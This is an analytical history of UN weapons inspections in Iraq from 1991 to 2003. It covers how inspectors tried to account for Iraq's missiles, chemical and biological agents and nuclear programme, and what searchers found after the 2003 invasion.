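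In June 1991 IAEA inspectors photographed hidden nuclear production equipment at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, after a confrontation. The committee then decided to get rid of much of the hidden material in secret. Over the following months crews blew up missiles and warheads in the desert, and foundry workers melted down components. Inspectors call this "unilateral destruction" because none of them were present. The destruction broke the resolution, even though the Council wanted these weapons gone. Iraq admitted it only in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated it had evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

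Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". But records did exist, since in late 1995 Iraq produced an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had deliberately made it impossible to establish what it had destroyed and how much, though a government hurrying to get rid of incriminating equipment might also have neglected to keep records.

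Normally an inspector counts a missile, notes its serial number and watches a crew crush it, but UNSCOM had to do what it called "forensic work", which nobody had planned for. Its teams excavated the destruction sites, sent fragments to laboratories, interviewed people who had taken part, and compared Iraq's dates with aerial photographs. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed five imported mobile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM checked photographs from that month and found that the launchers had not been destroyed then. Six years after the event, Iraq changed the date to October 1991.

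Iraq said it had sent ten vehicles carrying banned missile parts to a remote site, but another set of pictures showed more than 100 vehicles there. Iraq never explained the other 90 or so. Its crews had also scattered unrelated parts around the sites where they had destroyed warheads, so that inspectors would think they had found everything.

### Hussein Kamel's departure

UNSCOM at first underestimated how much checking this would take. In 1992 its inspectors examined the remains and found them partly consistent with the programmes Iraq had declared. UNSCOM then reported favourably to the Security Council on parts of Iraq's compliance.

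Hussein Kamel left for Jordan in August 1995. That month Iraqi officials led UNSCOM to a chicken farm at Haidar and handed over 150 crates of documents. Iraq also began to revise its declarations. It admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them, although until July it had denied having a biological weapons programme. For years it had insisted that an engineering effort called Project 1728 was mainly meant to develop welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. In November it acknowledged that the purpose had been to copy and produce engines for banned missiles. It also disclosed four flight tests in 1990 of missiles with Iraqi-made engines.

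Some work continued after the ceasefire. In 1993 Iraqi engineers worked on gyroscopes, the instruments that keep a missile on course. Officials said that the work lasted two weeks and relied on three original gyroscopes that an engineer had kept at home as a souvenir. After Kamel left, the government declared an amnesty for anyone who handed in banned parts, and more than a dozen gyroscopes turned up. That November, another shipment of gyroscopes was intercepted in Jordan on its way to Iraq. UNSCOM asked why Iraq needed parts for missiles that it had supposedly destroyed in 1991. Iraq may have kept some missiles, or it may have hoped to build new ones later.

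The crates UNSCOM received at the farm were only a selection. Officers of Iraq's Special Security Organization had seized the farm about ten days before UNSCOM gained access, and photographs showed that someone had removed several shipping containers shortly before the handover. The crates held nothing from the Ministry of Defence and no instructions for the final assembly of Iraq's main long-range missile. Iraq blamed Kamel personally for most of the concealment. In its *Letter Dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (1997), the IAEA asks whether the hoard was only duplicates and low-value equipment, given up so that Iraq could keep something better.

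UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and revised its earlier favourable conclusions, which had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it wanted documents or physical remains to support each claim. In the earlier formula, the finds at the farm raised p, the chance that Iraq was hiding something. They also showed that d, the chance that inspectors would find it, had been much lower than the inspectors had assumed, so their earlier clean reports were weaker evidence that Iraq was hiding nothing.

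### Accounting for 819 missiles

Inspectors had better independent evidence for Iraq's missiles than for any other part of the inquiry. Iraq had imported 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union and had modified more than half of them into the longer-range Al Hussein, which could fly about 650 kilometres. The supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other components, and the commission had no evidence of any other source. The total was therefore much more reliable than South Africa's production total, which inspectors had to reconstruct largely from the state's own records.

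| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| War with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some tests |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
| Supervised destruction, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM inspectors watched |
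| Secret destruction, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remains of 83 engines |

The entries add up to 819. In 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM excavated the remains of the 85 missiles in the last row, and laboratory analysis identified pieces of engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 had been "effectively accounted for".

The weakest large entry in the table is the 516 missiles listed as fired in the war with Iran. Independent sources confirmed only some of these firings, so Iraq could in principle have hidden a few missiles by claiming to have fired them. Excavating the pit could not reveal this, because the hidden missiles would never have been there. The table's total came from outside Iraq, but many of its entries depended on Iraqi paperwork.

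After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, recovered Iraqi papers that listed all 819 missiles by serial number. The UN had reportedly never seen these papers. Iraqi officials had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen, or claimed to have seen, what happened to the missiles. In an annex to its final report, the group concluded that the officials had probably based the official account of the secret destruction on these witnesses, without matching serial numbers. The group thought this method so prone to error that Iraq should probably not have given the results to the UN as its official position.

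The more careful Iraqi count, by serial number, came to 816 and left three missiles missing. An engineer's diary partly explained one of them. Technicians had put its engine into another missile for a flight test in December 1990, but the records listed that missile's original engine as the one that flew. Laboratory tests later showed that the original engine, by then in the debris, had never been fired. Iraqis had seen possible remains of the other two missiles in 1992 but could not find them again in 1996, and the serial number on one was partly illegible. The group still considered the accounts of these two incomplete.

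Iraq's declaration was unreliable in its details, but its total was nearly right, and American searchers found no hidden Scuds after the invasion. UNSCOM had good reason to distrust an account that kept changing. Some of the changes were lies, but others could have come from officials trying, years later, to work out what soldiers had buried in the desert.

### Warheads, propellant and Iraqi-built missiles

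UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported. Iraq might also have made its own, so UNSCOM checked other items that a hidden missile force would need.

Iraq declared 940 warheads, of which it had imported 819 and made or begun to make 121. By June 1998 inspectors had surveyed and excavated every place where Iraq said they might find warhead remains. They accounted for 43 to 45 of the 45 "special" warheads, designed for chemical or biological agents, that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. Traces of the nerve agent VX on some of them contradicted Iraq's account of their contents. About 50 conventional warheads were still missing, 25 imported and 25 Iraqi-made. UNSCOM presumed that it had collected all the remains, so it wanted to know why these 50 had left none. Its experts also said that some warheads might have been counted twice, but they could not resolve the matter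 without production records, which Iraq did not provide.

Propellant was another check, because Iraq had no other use for these missiles' fuel and oxidiser, which supplies the oxygen the fuel needs to burn. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 137 tonnes of fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, but gave no documents to support this. UNSCOM reasoned that if Iraq had kept any of this propellant, it had probably kept missiles too.

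The fuel figures are at least plausible. Iraq had fired or tested 686 of the missiles in the table and said it had used 661 tonnes of fuel, or nearly a tonne each. Out of a declared 818 tonnes, that left:

818 − 661 = 157 tonnes

The 133 missiles that Iraq never fired would have needed roughly that much. However, Iraq had given the figure of 818 without import documents, and UNSCOM had accepted the figure of 661 based on what each launch technically required. This calculation would not have revealed a modest hidden stock.

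The seven Iraqi-built missiles were the most worrying gap in the accounting because they could have been usable weapons. The inventory that Iraq produced in 1995 listed them alongside the 85 imported missiles. Iraq said they were training missiles, or only engines, and that it had destroyed them with the others. Inspectors found no remains of them at the destruction sites.

UNSCOM tried to settle the matter by counting the engine parts Iraq had made or bought. Iraq said it had made about 80 combustion chambers, but 54 to 57 of these were its estimate of how many it had rejected, which it could not document. It had also bought turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine. The supplier's records showed 35 pumps delivered, while Iraq said it had received 34 and the manufacturer had used up the last one in a test. Iraq also claimed to have tested some pumps about six months before they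 arrived.

Inspectors first found far fewer parts in the ground than Iraq had listed. Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing ones in 1992 and melted them. When the metal from the foundries did not account for them, Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers. Inspectors searched the rivers and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the declared 2 tonnes.

UNSCOM then gave up counting parts and compared weights. Iraq had declared 77 tonnes of melted metal and presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. The higher weight did not confirm Iraq's declaration, because the same foundries had been melting other scrap. Only 24 ingots showed any trace of engine parts, and only three turbopumps were recognisable in them.

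Finally, UNSCOM assessed what Iraq could have built. Foreign experts who met Iraqi engineers in Baghdad in July 1998 concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, though with production problems. They also judged that it could neither make gyroscopes nor assemble them from foreign parts. Iraq would therefore have needed imported gyroscopes to turn its own engines into accurate weapons, which limited the danger, although the findings did not show what had happened to the seven missiles. When a programme lacks reliable records, an estimate of what it could have built can be more useful than a long list of missing parts.

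### How the IAEA approached the nuclear programme

The IAEA's Action Team for Iraq faced the same concealment but had an easier question to answer, because a nuclear weapon needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Iraq would have needed large plants to make either. According to the agency's account, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq first tried to hide everything. It stripped uranium enrichment equipment from its sites at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and kept inspectors out of the places where it had hidden the equipment. Iraq revised its declaration on 7 July 1991 after a confrontation at Falluja, but it still denied that its centre at Al Atheer was for developing nuclear weapons.

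The team had destroyed or removed most of the programme's known equipment by the end of 1992. In February 1994 it removed the last weapon-usable material from Iraq, essentially research reactor fuel. It also excavated two sites south of Lake Tharthar to check Iraq's account of its secret destruction (IAEA, 1997).

The inspectors used the evidence to build what they called a "technically coherent picture" of the programme, from buying and processing uranium to designing a bomb. Coherence mattered because each stage limited what Iraq could do at the next. For example, Iraq could not have made a bomb core without an enrichment plant that had worked for long enough.

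From August 1994, a permanent group in Baghdad did the monitoring. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) reports nearly 1,500 inspections by the summer of 1998, most of them unannounced. In the last year of that period, the group carried out 473 inspections at some 180 locations, 66 of them at places it had never inspected before. It also visited sites where banned work would have been possible, even though nothing suggested that any had taken place.

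Inspectors also searched outside buildings, sampling water, sediment and living things from Iraq's main rivers and lakes. The tests were sensitive enough to detect radioactive isotopes from hospitals. Helicopters carrying radiation detectors flew over old nuclear sites in 1994, 1997 and 1998. These methods were best at detecting work that released radioactive material, and would not have found engineers designing a bomb on a computer.

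In October 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no indication that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon, had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, or still had equipment that could make a practically significant amount. It repeated these conclusions in 1998 and judged that Iraq's final declaration did not differ significantly from its own understanding of the programme.

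The agency could give no absolute assurance that Iraq had not kept centrifuge parts or copies of weapons documents. It also could not be sure of detecting computer studies or a small group of experimental centrifuges. If Iraq bought ready-made bomb material from abroad, monitoring inside the country would offer little protection, and the agency would have to depend on controls elsewhere.

This is why a few unresolved questions mattered. Papers from the Haidar farm showed that an intermediary had offered foreign help to Iraq's bomb programme and that Iraqi officials had asked for samples. In 1996 a senior Iraqi official promised to give the IAEA his file on such offers. Over the following months the man in charge of the file was on holiday, on sick leave or otherwise unavailable. In July 1997 the Iraqis told the inspectors that they had destroyed it. Iraq also mentioned a government committee,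 headed by Aziz, on limiting the damage from its treaty violations, then maintained that it had never existed. The IAEA worried that the committee might still be directing the concealment.

None of this showed that Iraq had a bomb or the means to make one. The agency kept monitoring Iraq on the assumption that its scientists still knew how to build one and would use any suitable material they got. That made the remaining questions less urgent, because the monitoring did not depend on Iraq's answers.

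### Who had to prove what

By 1998 Iraq wanted the inquiry to end. In June, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, gave Iraq a list of "priority issues" that included the warheads, the propellant and the seven missiles. Iraq rejected the list but agreed to work on some of the items for six weeks. According to UNSCOM (1998), Iraq refused to discuss VX, propellant or its concealment efforts.

On 3 August Aziz asked Butler to certify that Iraq had disarmed, and Butler refused. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy reports that Aziz accused Butler of dwelling on "minor issues which make no sense from the angle of disarmament". Iraq held that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. Two days later Iraq suspended cooperation with inspectors, except for monitoring at declared sites.

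Iraq had a serious argument. It had lost most of its oil income for seven years, and ordinary Iraqis were suffering. Inspectors had traced nearly every imported missile. If Iraq had destroyed the rest without proper records, it could not produce those records, however honest it was. It also had reason to doubt that answering questions would bring the process closer to an end. In 1997 it resisted writing a summary of its nuclear achievements because it feared provoking more discussion, offering to write it once "the nuclear file is closed". In 1998 it wrote the summary, and the IAEA judged it consistent with its own findings. That July the United States still saw no reason to close the file, and a divided Security Council took no action.

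UNSCOM's priority list also had no clear end point. The commission had narrowed its demands to the unaccounted-for weapons and set aside research and production capacity. It said that resolving every item would greatly increase confidence but would still not amount to a full accounting.

Disarmament Diplomacy reports that Butler replied that "disarmament by declaration" was impossible and that he needed evidence. In *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*, Butler (1998) remained convinced that the commission could finish quickly if Iraq made full disclosure. UNSCOM argued that the Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure and inspectors responsible for checking it, and that reversing these roles would invite serious error because Iraq controlled the most basic information. Inspectors had repeatedly found documents that Iraq had said did not exist, and the month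 before, Iraq had admitted misleading them for two years about its missile engine parts.

UNSCOM was right under the terms of the resolution. Iraq's rule would also have favoured whichever state hid its weapons best. But a state that had disarmed and destroyed the evidence could never fully satisfy UNSCOM's rule. After 2003 it emerged that Iraq had been much closer to this position than most governments had believed. UNSCOM could not have known this in 1998, in large part because Iraq had lied.

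The Council called the suspension "totally unacceptable". Disarmament Diplomacy (1998) reports that on 9 September the Council stopped its regular reviews of sanctions until Iraq resumed cooperation. Inspectors left Iraq on 16 December, hours before American and British aircraft began bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

### Monitoring without a finished account

In January 1999 the Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead a panel of experts on what to do next. Its report, the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), concludes that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes. It mentions a possible impasse and diminishing returns from further investigation under existing procedures. It also notes that both UNSCOM and the IAEA had accepted in practice that "100% of verification may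 be an unattainable goal".

UNSCOM had designed its monitoring on the assumption that it would first get a full account of the past, and had kept the search for old weapons separate. The panel suggested combining the two. Inspectors would assume that Iraq had kept the knowledge needed to restart a programme, watch for the critical steps it would have to take, and investigate unresolved discrepancies along the way. Inspections would have to be more intrusive if Iraq explained less.

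This sensibly avoided the argument over proof, because inspectors can check a factory today even when nobody can reconstruct what happened to a missile in 1991. It would be less effective against weapons already hidden, which need no factory. It also required inspectors to be in the country, and the panel told the UN Security Council that even the best system would be useless without Iraqi acceptance. Meanwhile, the inspectors' knowledge of Iraq was going out of date.

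UNMOVIC and the IAEA resumed inspections in November 2002, under the threat of war. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, a progress report written during the inspections, describes more than a hundred specialists making dozens of visits a week. It quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, calling their presence "an important deterrent".

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American officials had argued that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the IAEA found this unlikely. It also found that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and the searches that followed found no revived nuclear programme.

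## Iraq's chemical and biological weapons: the gaps and what lay behind them

UNSCOM had traced nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles with the help of serial numbers and a supplier's list, but chemical and biological agents have no serial numbers. Inspectors had to estimate how much Iraq had made and how much it had used in the war with Iran, then allow for whatever had leaked, decayed or been buried in the desert. This left them with a list of amounts they could not account for. In 2003 the American and British governments treated several of these as weapons that Iraq still had, and after the invasion their own searchers could check whether those weapons existed.

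### Why agents are harder to count than missiles

Iraq made its chemical agents from simpler chemicals called precursors. A plant never turns all its raw material into product, and the share it loses varies from batch to batch, so even exact purchase records give only a rough figure for output. In its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM reported that Iraq had declared 20,150 tonnes of key precursors and said it had used 14,500 tonnes. That should have left 5,650 tonnes, but Iraq declared that only 3,915 tonnes remained in January 1991. It attributed the 1,735-tonne difference to poor delivery records, rough consumption figures, and spills and leaks.

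This was a convenient excuse, but some of the errors produced a surplus instead of a shortfall. By the same calculation, Iraq should have had 477 tonnes left of one chemical used to make the nerve agent tabun, but UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 576 tonnes. A state hiding a stock has no reason to hand over more than its records require, so the extra 99 tonnes suggest bad bookkeeping.

Mustard, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs, made up about 70 per cent of Iraq's chemical arsenal. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives Iraq's declared production as 2,850 tonnes. Iraq said it had used 2,070 tonnes and discarded 100, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 596:

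2,850 − 2,070 − 100 − 596 = 84 tonnes

UNMOVIC attributed an uncertainty of up to about 80 tonnes of agent to some 450 aerial bombs and 550 artillery shells. This gap is 3 per cent of production. It would disappear if Iraq had overstated its output by 3 per cent, and it would double if Iraqi forces had used 4 per cent less than Iraq claimed.

Agents also decay. According to Iraqi quality-control records that UNSCOM found, technicians filled rockets with nerve agent for immediate use, because it degraded within months and some rockets leaked. Missing agent may therefore be harmless by the time anyone looks for it. In 1998 Iraq pressed for a "quality assessment" of whether any biological agent could have survived. UNSCOM replied that it did not know how Iraq had stored the agent, and that the Security Council had banned such weapons whatever their condition. If a state has poured its agent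 onto the ground, soil tests can identify it but cannot measure how much was poured.

Finding a piece of equipment or a munition proves little about what its owner did with it. Much of the equipment has civilian uses. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can make either vaccine or anthrax. Munitions can also be converted, and Iraq presented documents showing that it had turned 15,616 empty shells bought for chemical agents into ordinary explosive ones.

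Foreign suppliers could have helped, as the missile supplier had, but many did not give UNSCOM the information it asked for. UNSCOM could not verify purchases of several thousand tonnes of precursors, including several hundred tonnes for VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents.

Inspectors did better with the shells and bombs themselves. Iraq declared 127,941 chemical and biological munitions, filled and empty, as of January 1991. By 1999, about 650 (2 per cent) of the 28,615 filled munitions and 17,900 (18 per cent) of the 99,326 empty ones were unaccounted for. Iraq said it had melted down most of the missing empty ones. UNSCOM found 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880, and it attributed discrepancies of several hundred to the difficulty of counting large piles. The accounting started from Iraq's declared totals, which UNSCOM warned it had not always verified.

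### VX, mustard shells and two disputes over bombs

In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on VX. It declared 0.26 tonnes of the agent in March 1995 and 3.9 tonnes in 1996. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* credits these admissions to purchase records, document searches, interviews, defectors, supplier information and chemical samples, none of which would have been enough alone.

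Iraq said it made 2.4 tonnes of VX in five trial runs between late 1987 and May 1988, and 1.5 tonnes in a run in 1990. It said both lots had decayed quickly and workers had poured them away. Documents supported its account of the earlier runs, but it had almost none for 1990. To explain this, it gave inspectors handwritten notes of an oral order to destroy any evidence of VX. Soil from the dump sites contained traces of a VX breakdown product and of a stabiliser, a chemical that slows the agent's decay. These traces supported Iraq's account but did not confirm the amount, so the 1.5 tonnes remained unaccounted for. Experts whom UNSCOM convened in February 1998 thought Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes of VX by 1991, "albeit of an uncertain quality". This estimate of capacity was at least twelve times the amount Iraq had declared.

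Iraq also denied ever putting VX into a weapon, apart from three bombs and a rocket filled for storage tests. In spring 1998 UNSCOM sampled fragments of the special missile warheads that Iraq had blown up in secret, and one laboratory found VX breakdown products and a stabiliser. Iraq disputed the result, and UNSCOM sent other fragments to three laboratories. All three found a compound left by decontamination, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX. An expert meeting that October concluded that the combined findings conflicted with Iraq's claim that the warheads had held only alcohol.

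The tests were good evidence that Iraq had lied about the warheads, though weaker than the first result alone suggested. They were not evidence of a remaining stock, since UNSCOM had already found nearly all of these warheads as scrap. Inspectors first examined the warhead remains in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until six years later. UNMOVIC later made it a rule to send samples to at least two laboratories, keep a portion, and give another to Iraq. It also advised inspectors to sample early and routinely.

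The 550 artillery shells filled with mustard were a smaller matter. Iraq said it had "lost" them shortly after the Gulf War, and that there was no need to look for them because the mustard would have decayed long ago. Inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site, and tests in April 1998 found the contents still 94 to 97 per cent pure. UNMOVIC later found mustard that was still highly pure after more than twelve years. Iraq's claim about decay was wrong, so the missing shells could still have been usable.

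However, Iraq had filled about 70,000 such shells, so less than 1 per cent were missing, and those held only a couple of tonnes of mustard. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission told UNMOVIC that the 550 might not be real losses, because Iraq had based its accounts on approximations. This explanation was plausible because the rocket count had been wrong by 425, but it came twelve years late and contradicted the earlier one.

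A much larger gap appeared in July 1998, when an inspector found a document at Iraqi air force headquarters listing the chemical bombs used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it, even when the Security Council demanded it. According to the document, the air force had used 6,526 fewer bombs against Iran than Iraq had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard, which is roughly twelve times the gap in the mustard balance. UNSCOM said this invalidated the starting point of its accounting, because every estimate of what Iraq had left in 1991 depended on what it had used before then.

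Iraq eventually gave the document to UNMOVIC. It said an officer had compiled the list in 1995 without figures from three airbases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. Missing records would make the total too low, which is the direction of the discrepancy. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when its inspections ended. Another reason to doubt that Iraq had kept thousands of these bombs since 1988 is that, according to Iraqi documents, many mustard bombs leaked as the decaying agent built up pressure inside them. Still, inspectors had reason to be suspicious of the document because Iraqi officials had seized it from an inspector.

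The other dispute was over the R-400, a bomb that Iraq developed in 1990 for low-flying aircraft and filled with chemical or biological agents. Iraq declared 1,200 of them in 1992 and raised the figure to 1,550 after admitting its biological programme. It said it had secretly destroyed more than 1,000, including 157 filled with biological agents. UNSCOM could not verify the destruction of about 500 because of the state of the remains, and UNMOVIC later estimated that 300 to 350 or more were unaccounted for. UNSCOM tried to estimate the most bombs Iraq could have made by tracing the parachute tail sections, which came from an imported bomb. Iraq supplied the figures, but inspectors left before they could check them.

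Iraq's account of its 157 biological R-400 bombs was false in at least one respect. Photographs showed some of them at an undeclared airbase in October 1991, by which time Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all. In February 2003 Iraq began digging again at the Azzizziyah firing range, where it said it had blown them up. By 3 March its crews had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments, the remains of about a hundred bombs if each base plate came from a separate one. UNSCOM had earlier accounted for up to 60, so the two sets of finds together might account for all 157 if no bomb was counted twice. UNMOVIC doubted that the digging could settle the matter, because chemical and biological R-400s had identical base plates.

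### How growth media exposed the biological programme

While Iraq was still denying that it had a biological weapons programme, inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, every year from 1991 to 1994. Iraq said the plant was for vaccines or for protein grown from microbes. The inspectors noticed bunker-like buildings, air defences and a weak economic case for making protein there. But samples from the equipment tested negative, and the plant lacked the safety barriers that the inspectors, among the best specialists in the field, thought anyone handling deadly microbes would want. According to UNMOVIC, the inspectors had wrongly judged Iraq by the safety standards of developed countries.

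Inspectors also cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which a foreign company had built for legitimate purposes. Iraq had made a biological agent there after only minor adjustments to the plant. Inspectors took no samples there before 1995.

Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture microbes, exposed its biological weapons programme. Iraq imported more than 40 tonnes in 1988 alone, and its small biotechnology industry had no civilian use for such quantities. Iraq could clean its fermenters before inspectors arrived, but it could not alter its foreign suppliers' records of the sales.

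As part of a cover story, Iraq transferred its leftover growth media to Kimadia, a state company that distributed medicines, in June 1991, before the first biological inspection. Officials then drew up false papers showing that the media already used for weapons had gone to hospitals, and they chose regions where there had been riots so that nobody could trace it. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the unexplained media to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until after Hussein Kamel's departure.

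### Why UNSCOM could not draw up a biological balance

UNSCOM could arrange Iraq's figures for missiles and chemical weapons into a balance and mark the doubtful entries, but it declined to do so for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance".

Iraq's accounting was circular. It had production documents only for 1990 and extrapolated to earlier years. It calculated the growth media it had used from the amount of agent it had made, and the agent it had put into weapons from the number of weapons. It could not document the number of weapons either, and officials called some of the figures guesses.

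Iraq's account of its missile warheads shows how easily it could revise its figures. It declared that it had filled five with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin, but in 1998 tests found traces of anthrax on fragments of at least seven. An Iraqi official then suggested that the figures should be reversed, with 16 for anthrax and five for toxin, and Iraq insisted that its total production was unchanged. By Iraq's own figures, a warhead held 145 litres and an R-400 bomb 85 litres. The extra 11 anthrax warheads would therefore have needed 1,595 litres, as much as about 19 bombs held. To make up the difference, officials suggested that fewer bombs had contained anthrax.

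Iraq's figures for peptone, one of the growth media, balanced perfectly. Iraq declared 1,500 kilograms bought, 45 used, 705 lost and 750 remaining:

1,500 − 45 − 705 − 750 = 0

UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had chosen the figure of 705 to make its accounts balance. Iraq said that thieves had taken most of this material from a school where staff had stored it during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that the theft had never happened. Iraq's balance of zero was therefore worse evidence than an honestly reported gap would have been.

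UNSCOM calculated the minimum amounts of growth media that Iraq had failed to explain: 460 kilograms of casein, 80 of thioglycollate broth, 520 of yeast extract and 1,100 of peptone. The yeast extract could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax, about three times the 8,445 litres that Iraq had declared, if Iraq had used all of it for anthrax and had enough of everything else. The commission warned that the estimate was uncertain because many of the containers had been opened or mislabelled, and said it did not know whether Iraq had kept or used the missing media.

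International experts rejected Iraq's biological declarations in four reviews. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one panel of experts from 13 countries unanimously found the latest version "not acceptable".

### UNMOVIC's list of March 2003

When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC inherited these questions. Its working document, completed on 6 March 2003, grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. For each cluster it suggested what Iraq could do to resolve the issues, partly to protect Iraq from inspectors raising their demands. Some suggestions were practical, such as naming the officer who had compiled the air force list. Others asked Iraq to present any remaining bombs or provide credible evidence of their destruction, which left Iraq with the same problem as in 1998.

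UNMOVIC put most issues on the list because Iraq's account lacked convincing evidence. The evidence contradicted Iraq's account only "in a few cases". The VX traces and the photographs of R-400s contradicted what Iraq had said, whereas for most of the missing empty shells Iraq could not prove its account.

For the years after 1998, UNMOVIC had no declared stocks or weapons plants to start from. Governments supplied intelligence about truck-mounted biological factories and underground laboratories. Inspectors searched the sites they could identify, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found no underground facility of interest. They could not rule out the truck-mounted factories, which would have been easy to dismantle.

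Inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse and a few more elsewhere. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. UNMOVIC took this as a sign that Iraq had no complete inventory. It also ruled that the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown 183 kilometres in a test, broke the 150-kilometre limit, and on 1 March Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision. Inspectors had detected no banned chemical or biological work since 1998. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq's chemical and biological bombs were "presumably eliminated" but that Iraq could easily make more, and it could not rule out that some R-400s remained.

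### From "unaccounted for" to "hidden"

Political leaders used the same numbers with fewer qualifications. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush said that the United Nations had concluded in 1999 that Iraq had enough biological material for more than 25,000 litres of anthrax, and that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying it. The figure is close to UNSCOM's calculation from the missing yeast extract, but Bush left out the uncertainties.

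On 5 February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, correctly told the Security Council that the 550 mustard shells and the 6,500 bombs with their 1,000 tonnes of agent were unaccounted for. But he also gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq then had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. On 18 March Tony Blair, the British prime minister, read a similar list to Parliament and called it "palpably absurd" to suppose that Saddam had decided on his own initiative to destroy the weapons. Blair was describing a decision made in the previous few years, whereas Iraq claimed to have destroyed them in 1991.

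The inspectors had partly encouraged this reading. UNSCOM had written in 1999 that if Iraq could not settle the priority issues, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for other gaps. Some governments also relied on separate intelligence, much of it wrong, that Iraq was still making weapons, and the old gaps made that intelligence easier to believe.

Soon after the invasion, Conetta (2003) argued in *Disarming Iraq* that the inspectors' method depended on the fragile assumption that Iraq could give a detailed and consistent account of everything it had made over two decades, including two wars. Conetta, of the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, pointed out that even the Pentagon struggled with its accounts in peacetime. More than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no hidden stores, which should have reduced suspicion of a large one. Iraq could not train with hidden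 weapons or test them, and the older agents were decaying. Conetta inferred that any remaining capability was probably not "especially large, ready, or reliable".

### What searchers found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group published its main report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent, though it could not document all of this. The group believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had let others think Iraq might still have them, largely to deter Iran.

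The group also reported that members of the biological programme had dumped some of the missing anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it. The inspectors were right that the account of the destruction did not fit the evidence, but the agent no longer existed.

Iraq still had old chemical weapons, however. C. J. Chivers reported in The New York Times in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. More than 2,400 of them were nerve-agent rockets buried at a single base. Many of the weapons were corroded, but some still injured soldiers. Rockets had not been on UNSCOM's list of priority issues. The searches found thousands of forgotten munitions that the list had not emphasised, but no usable arsenal where it had suggested one.

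| Gap | Size | What probably lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| VX | 1.5 tonnes of a declared 3.9 | Years of concealment, then real destruction without records |
| Mustard shells | 550 | Poor records or real loss; nobody has identified the batch |
| Aerial bombs used against Iran | 6,526, with about 1,000 tonnes of agent | Incomplete air force records |
| R-400 bombs | 300 to 500 | Real destruction, with false details about dates and contents |
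| Growth media | At least 2,160 kilograms | Concealed production and invented losses; the rest is unknown |

The judgements on bombs and shells are inferences from the failure to find a stock, since no one has produced the missing records. The VX account is the least settled, and UNMOVIC notes that even the Iraq Survey Group found Iraq's explanation of its VX production and weapons inadequate. Concealment and real loss often coincided, because Iraq destroyed weapons partly to conceal that it had had them.

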